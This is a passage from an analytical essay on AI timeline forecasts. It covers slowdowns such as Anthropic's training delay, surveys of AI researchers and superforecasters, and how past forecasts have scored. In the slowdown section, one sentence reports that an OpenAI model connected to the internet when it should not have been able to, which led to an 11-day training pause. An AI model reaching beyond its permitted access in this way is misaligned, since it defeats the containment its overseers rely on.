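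Ord argues that informed people disagree too much for anyone to justify a narrow range. A forecaster who gives one must think that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be right. He also points out that the experts' own distributions are broad. At the time, Kokotajlo's most likely year for TED-AI was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker would learn more from hearing that TED-AI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now than from hearing "4 years".

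The first argument is weaker when some experts have better evidence than others. METR's staff have seen data from inside Anthropic that most forecasters haven't, so someone who trusts their judgment can reasonably narrow the early part of the range. Dismissing the latest dates is harder to justify, because nobody has seen how AI research proceeds after growth in computation slows.

Ord argues that a broad forecast doesn't justify picking whichever date is convenient. He compares people who do this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He recommends preparing for early arrival while also starting work that takes years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. By 2035 the leading companies, governments and technologies could be different, so plans that depend on today's details may be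 useless.

### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments can also choose to go slower. This is a separate cause of delay, which many forecasts leave out.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic may postpone the run again if its safeguards aren't ready, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models for 11 days in September, after one of them connected to the internet when it shouldn't have been able to.

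Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the AI Futures Project's model slightly understates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so a training run that starts later can use better methods. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both claims can be true, since a delay can use up much of one company's lead while barely changing when dangerous capabilities arrive.

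Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the delay. Only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start and when it will. But the company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

Waiting before using a new model for AI research has a larger effect, because each model helps build the next and the wait is repeated for each one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept this up while AI took over its research, the median delay would be about two weeks for the Superhuman AI Researcher and four weeks for TED-AI. Amodei wants a law that requires every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If the law started in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, it would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher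 by about two months and TED-AI by 3.5 to 5 months. Even a five-month delay is smaller than the usual error in a forecast.

Delays of years would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes coordination with China alongside continued export controls. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would allow a slowdown, and none had a clear answer. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Trump rejected it and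 China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

An agreement would also have to keep up with better algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. If the parties banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, then after five years at that pace a developer could match a model trained at the limit with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, little more than GPT-3 needed in 2020. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The low figures for Claude suggest that this problem is already close. Limiting the computation that companies use for research could also slow algorithmic progress, and Tadepalli argues that the importance of experiments at Anthropic supports such a limit.

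An agreement that worked could delay the dates much more than anything companies have done alone. Suppose that, in the two-rate forecast, it took effect at the start of 2028 and cut the yearly chance from 10% to 1% for ten years, after which the remaining years at 10% resumed. The median would move from 2033 to 2042. For someone who thought such an agreement had a 30% chance of happening, the median would be 2038.

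## What surveys and expert panels say, and how they have scored

Most of the latest dates predicted for capable AI come from surveys. These collect quick answers from hundreds or thousands of people, so they show what AI researchers in general expect. But few respondents work out a date step by step. Some of the forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known series. It asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task (HLMI) or every occupation (FAOL) better and more cheaply than people. These are the years in which the pooled forecasts reach 50%:

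| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2023 AI Impacts emailed 18,459 working addresses, offered each respondent $50 and heard from 15% of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that most groups responded at similar rates, but researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. The respondents' pooled forecast gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2037.

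The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 10% of those invited replied, and the analysis leaves out several hundred people who were invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because the survey draws its names from conferences where those companies now publish less. The answers also predate nearly all the progress described in the earlier sections.

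The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the same researchers' forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average, and most of the tasks also in the 2016 survey had later dates in 2023 than in 2016. The respondents seem to have changed their general impression of AI much more than their expectations about the steps toward HLMI, so the 13-year shift is weak evidence that they had learned something about when HLMI will arrive.

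Expert surveys haven't moved steadily toward earlier dates either. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. That median is close to the one from the 2023 survey, though the two surveys asked different people.

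### Why two similar questions differ by 69 years

In 2023 the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) received 1,714 answers, and the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) received 774. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap between the two forecast dates is hard to explain by the technology itself.

The survey question on full automation of labor (FAOL) asked when it would be feasible, not when it would be adopted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, misreads the question by saying that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, a requirement that would explain a long delay.

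Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in how they asked. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. This could explain a 69-year gap only if researchers thought such a disruption very likely. The second difference seems more important. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and thinks of typical tasks.

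Answers to a separate question support the earlier date. Researchers estimated what share of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If that pace continued, reaching human level would take a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But one area of AI is much narrower than all human work, so the last areas should take longer than the median one.

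Forecasts also depend on the form of the question. A randomly chosen half of the respondents named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The others gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. For HLMI, the first group's pooled answers reached 50% after 17 years and the second group's after 34.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers, which show the same effect for FAOL. The median respondent gave FAOL even odds within 70 years when asked for a year, but only a 10% chance within 50 years when asked for a probability.

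### How pooling the answers changes the date

Each respondent gives three combinations of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each respondent's three points, then averages everyone's curves year by year. With only two parameters, the curve can't always pass through all three points. One respondent thought an event had a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave a 99.98% chance. Adamczewski found that such errors hardly affect the pooled result.

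Averaging matters more. Suppose three out of five researchers give FAOL a 2% chance by 2040, and the other two give it 60%. The average is 25%, but the median is 2%. For late years the average falls below the median, because a minority who think FAOL may never happen pull it down while most researchers are nearly certain.

Adamczewski recalculated the 2023 forecasts and added a version that combines HLMI and FAOL and takes the median respondent instead of the average:

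| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 2843 in the middle row shows how far a pessimistic minority can move an average. For the years around 2080 and 2100, one camp of researchers puts the probability of FAOL near zero and another puts it near 100%. The published date of 2116 is roughly when the average of these two opposed views passes 50%, so it doesn't describe what a typical researcher thinks.

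Combining the answers to the two questions gives 2073. This makes sense if both questions are about the same event and neither wording is better. But if thinking about the hardest occupation distorted the FAOL answers, the combined date is also too late. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the average, and would rather quote a range than a single year. Even a range leaves out much of the disagreement, since the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

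The researchers' dates also depend on how they view automated research. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some of them about the argument that AI doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, and 47% thought it unlikely. Most of the AI Futures Project's early dates depend on this kind of feedback loop, so someone who believes it has started at Anthropic has a specific reason to expect earlier dates than these researchers gave.

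A newer poll gives much earlier dates, but it is small. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much easier to satisfy than HLMI. More than half also said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, in line with the AAAI survey. From these percentages, at least 18% must have thought a breakthrough was needed and still said that AGI exists or is at most five years away.

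### The superforecasters of 2022

AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting. Superforecasters, by contrast, earned their title by outperforming others in forecasting tournaments on shorter-term questions, mainly about politics and economics. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another with written arguments. They could win prizes for good arguments and for accuracy. For events too distant to wait for, the organizers instead rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring.

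One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median answers:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% |

A straight line between the superforecasters' last two figures reaches 50% around 2077. Only about 30 superforecasters and five AI experts answered, so the last row is little more than a few individual opinions. The "all experts" group included people who specialize in nuclear or biological risks.

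The superforecasters also predicted some of the inputs to Cotra's model of the brain's computation. Combined with Cotra's own estimates of how much computation training would require, their inputs give a 3% chance that transformative AI will be affordable by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100. The median is about 2080, compared with about 2050 in Cotra's original report. Since the training estimates were Cotra's own, the superforecasters must have expected affordable effective compute to grow more slowly than she did. Astral Codex Ten found that even her assumption was far too low, so this part of their forecast has already failed. That doesn't show that their view of AGI was wrong, because the result also depends, as Hadshar warns, on many of Cotra's assumptions that the superforecasters never endorsed.

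A survey after the tournament suggests that the superforecasters' long-range views were not very settled. Those who answered it gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, while their earlier answers about Bostrom imply roughly 42%. The survey question set a harder standard (cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation), but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Their median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year was 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, even though the longer period includes the shorter one.

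The timing was also unlucky. The forecasters finished on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The date from the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, also runs the LEAP panel, whose eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this if it happened. AGI here means a system for sale that outperforms strong professionals in every primarily non-physical occupation at an acceptable cost.

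The median expert put the chance before 2100 at 80%. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the chances together gives a forecast that is easier to compare with others:

| By the end of | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

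The remaining 20% is the chance that the panel doesn't recognize AGI this century.

These overall figures are approximate because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance that AGI arrives before 2100 at 30%, 80% and 95%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 50%, 20% and 80%. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives overall chances of 15%, 16% and 76%, with a median of 16%. Calculating the exact median would require each panelist's pair of answers.

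The answer also depends on when the panel will agree that a system meets the definition, which may not be when one first does. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the other panelists will take five years to accept it should answer 2040. A similar problem affected an earlier LEAP question. Comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised its report after titotal and others explained that it had presented predictions about the panel's opinion as predictions about AI.

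LEAP's superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying as before gives roughly a 40% chance by 2047, about twice what the superforecasters of 2022 gave for 2050. The questions and the people differ, but the increase is consistent with forecasts moving much earlier in less than four years. The panel expects a lot from AI despite its late AGI date. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, on average, experts gave a 70% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will at least match that of electricity.

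### Metaculus and the companies' leaders

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a forecast and revise it at any time. In a July 2026 copy of the site, users' median date was September 3, 2027 for "weakly general AI" and November 8, 2030 for the first "general AI". Both dates are far earlier than LEAP's.

Part of the difference comes from the definitions. Metaculus sets lists of tests, and Hadshar describes an XPT question that shares some criteria with the harder Metaculus one. The XPT question required a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test against people trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. A system could do all this and still be unable to hold a job for a year. The forecasts also depend on who takes part, and *Explaining a subtle but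 important error in the LEAP survey* notes that Metaculus attracts many people from online communities where belief in early AGI is common.

The median has also moved back and forth. For the harder question, it was 2040 in October 2022. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed April 2030 in a copy from early 2025. The median was June 2033 in October 2025 and back in 2030 by July 2026. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later and then earlier over roughly the same period, so the two forecasts probably responded to the same news and don't independently confirm each other.

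Company leaders have given the earliest dates. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Amodei said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027, AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things." Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025. By then, AI was better than most people at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but it could not do most jobs. Amodei's prediction has a year left.

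Amodei also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code sometime between June and September 2025, and perhaps essentially all of it by March 2026. Redwood Research judged that the 90% prediction had not come true. More than a year later, Google's figure was still only a little over 75%. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of progress anyway, since Anthropic's employees reported speedups of only 20% to 40% when AI was probably already writing most of the code they kept.

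In autumn 2025, Redwood Research worked out the milestones AI would have to reach for Anthropic to have "powerful AI" by March 2027. By September 2026, AI would have to make research engineers about five times as fast. Agents would also have to complete most randomly chosen engineering tasks that take a person many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks. Estimates of the speedup have come near the required level, with Kokotajlo putting it at 2 times in August and Cotra putting it at about 10 times for research labor at Anthropic in November. Agents are much further behind on the tasks, as OpenAI's finished only 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours in October. By this standard, progress is well behind Anthropic's prediction, although Redwood would wait until July 2027 before calling the prediction false.

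Redwood's own extrapolation was too slow on a different measure. Redwood expected METR's time horizons to reach 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview reached both in April.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company would have a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. The only intermediate goal so far is a research intern, a target OpenAI announced it had met in September 2026. OpenAI sets these goals, decides what counts as meeting them and employs the people who work on them, so meeting them is weaker evidence than a correct forecast by an outsider.

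### How recent forecasts have scored

Benjamin Todd, a member of the LEAP panel who argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. He found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and suggests that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

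The table combines forecasts that Todd scored with others from LEAP:

| What people forecast | Who | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd, 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | LEAP experts | 14% in 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
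| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by April 2026 |
| The same | LEAP superforecasters | 3.5 hours | The same |
| The same | The public | 3 hours | The same |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The largest error was in mathematics. The AI researchers' median date for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem was 28 years too late. The LEAP panel's experts were also too slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve such a problem by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee it, and Gary Marcus dismissed his prediction in 2025 as "pure fantasy."

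The researchers' date for solving open problems in mathematics is also inconsistent with their forecast for HLMI. A machine that can do every task better than people must be able to solve those problems, yet respondents to the December 2024 survey gave even odds of HLMI by 2042, 12 years earlier than for the mathematics. Different respondents answered different questions, but the mismatch is another sign that they didn't get the HLMI date by adding up the steps needed to reach it.

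The LEAP experts' median forecast for programming in 2026 was already far too low when the year began. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that results on the programming test had outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations. For time horizons, the medians were nearly right about the length but put it eight months too late, and Todd did better with a forecast of 6 hours. He was probably too optimistic only about revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion at the leading companies by the end of 2026.

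The *AI 2027* scenario also predicted too little revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, though, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that progress has run at 70% to 90% of the pace the scenario predicted.

Todd attributes some of his errors to the speedup that began in 2024. Early in 2025 nobody could tell whether it would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress then continued on the new trend. He also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as from 10% to 20%, so AI can score only a few percent on a test a year or two before mastering it.

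### How far the scoring can be trusted

These misses are not independent. Better reasoning models raised scores in mathematics and programming, lengthened time horizons and brought in revenue, so one wrong assumption about the speed of progress could explain all seven rows of the table. That makes them closer to one or two pieces of evidence than seven. The forecasts also cover only 18 months, during which AI progress happened to speed up.

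Other reviews find much smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts for that year's benchmarks with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their only large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

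The 2016 survey also held up well for several years. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the survey's 32 milestones after ChatGPT appeared and found that the researchers had been about right overall. So AI researchers don't have a constant bias that a reader could correct by, say, halving every predicted wait, but they did poorly when progress changed speed.

Forecasters have also erred in different directions on different subjects. An analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found that participants in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computation, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures. Todd's review shows a similar pattern. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI companies' revenue is an exception, but it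 measures what customers spend on AI, and a company can spend a lot on agents that still need supervision.

### Earlier failures of optimism

For most of the history of AI, the embarrassing forecasts were the ones that expected progress too soon. According to Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, the researchers who organized the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, expected a "two-month, ten-man study" to bring significant progress on language, creativity and self-improving machines. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

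Self-driving cars are a more recent example. In 2016 Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. It didn't, and Obsolete points out that autonomous vehicles still need some human intervention. Karpathy drew on this experience when he forecast that agents would take a decade.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that within five years computers would read medical scans better than any radiologist and the profession would disappear. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation for why the profession has survived. In his account, cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, so they still needed radiologists. He had also based his picture of the job on one former student, who only interpreted scans and never talked to people.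 He estimates that about a hundred AI systems for reading scans now have federal approval.

Hinton was therefore much closer to the truth about the task than about the job. Simon was wrong about both, since computers in 1985 could do very little of what people do at work. The agents of 2026 already do a good deal of it, so Simon's error is a poor guide to how long the rest will take. Hinton's error is more relevant, because many forecasts that AI will match people soon still use what it can do on a well-defined task to predict when it will replace the person who does that task.

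These examples are famous failures, and people rarely retell forecasts that turned out roughly right, so they are poor evidence of how often optimists are wrong. The 2016 survey is a fairer test because it includes every milestone, regardless of how accurate the forecast was.

### Whether benchmark errors rule out late dates

The blogger Hanania notes in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that predictions that AI would improve very fast have come true, but predictions that it would transform the world have not. A forecaster who was wrong about how fast AI would improve might still be right to expect a long delay before it transforms the world.

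An invented example shows how much the mathematics result should change someone's mind. At the end of 2024, a forecaster is divided between three views and asks how likely each one makes it that AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026:

| View | Weight before | Chance of the result on this view | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is improving slowly at everything | 40% | 1% | 6% |
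| AI is improving quickly, but mainly at work that is easy to check | 40% | 10% | 63% |
| AI will soon match skilled people at whole jobs | 20% | 10% | 31% |

The result almost eliminates the first view. It raises the chance of an early date from 20% to 31%, but most of the probability goes to the second view, under which the date could still be decades away. Someone who forecast a late date because they expected AI to be slow at mathematics has to revise it substantially, but someone like Narayanan, who already expected AI to keep improving at such work, has much less reason to.

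Evidence from real jobs can separate the second view from the third. Naam showed that in 2026 the optimists overestimated the length of tasks that agents complete inside companies. In the same months, their forecasts for mathematics and revenue proved too cautious.

LEAP's date of 2050 shows how much this distinction affects forecasts. In the same survey, the median expert expected agents to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Starting from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in April 2026, METR's trend reaches eight hours in September 2026 if the horizon doubles every four months, and in January 2027 if it doubles every seven. If the trend has held, the experts' forecast was about three and a half years too late.

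They expected to wait about four years for a benchmark result that took only five to nine months. If their AGI forecast is too late by the same number of years, their median moves from 2050 to about 2046. If they instead overestimated the wait for AGI by the same proportion, it shrinks from 24 years to between three and five, and AGI would arrive between 2029 and 2031. The first correction suits someone who thinks that most of the remaining wait comes from judgment, reliability and other abilities that software tests hardly measure. The second assumes that those abilities will improve as fast as the scores have.
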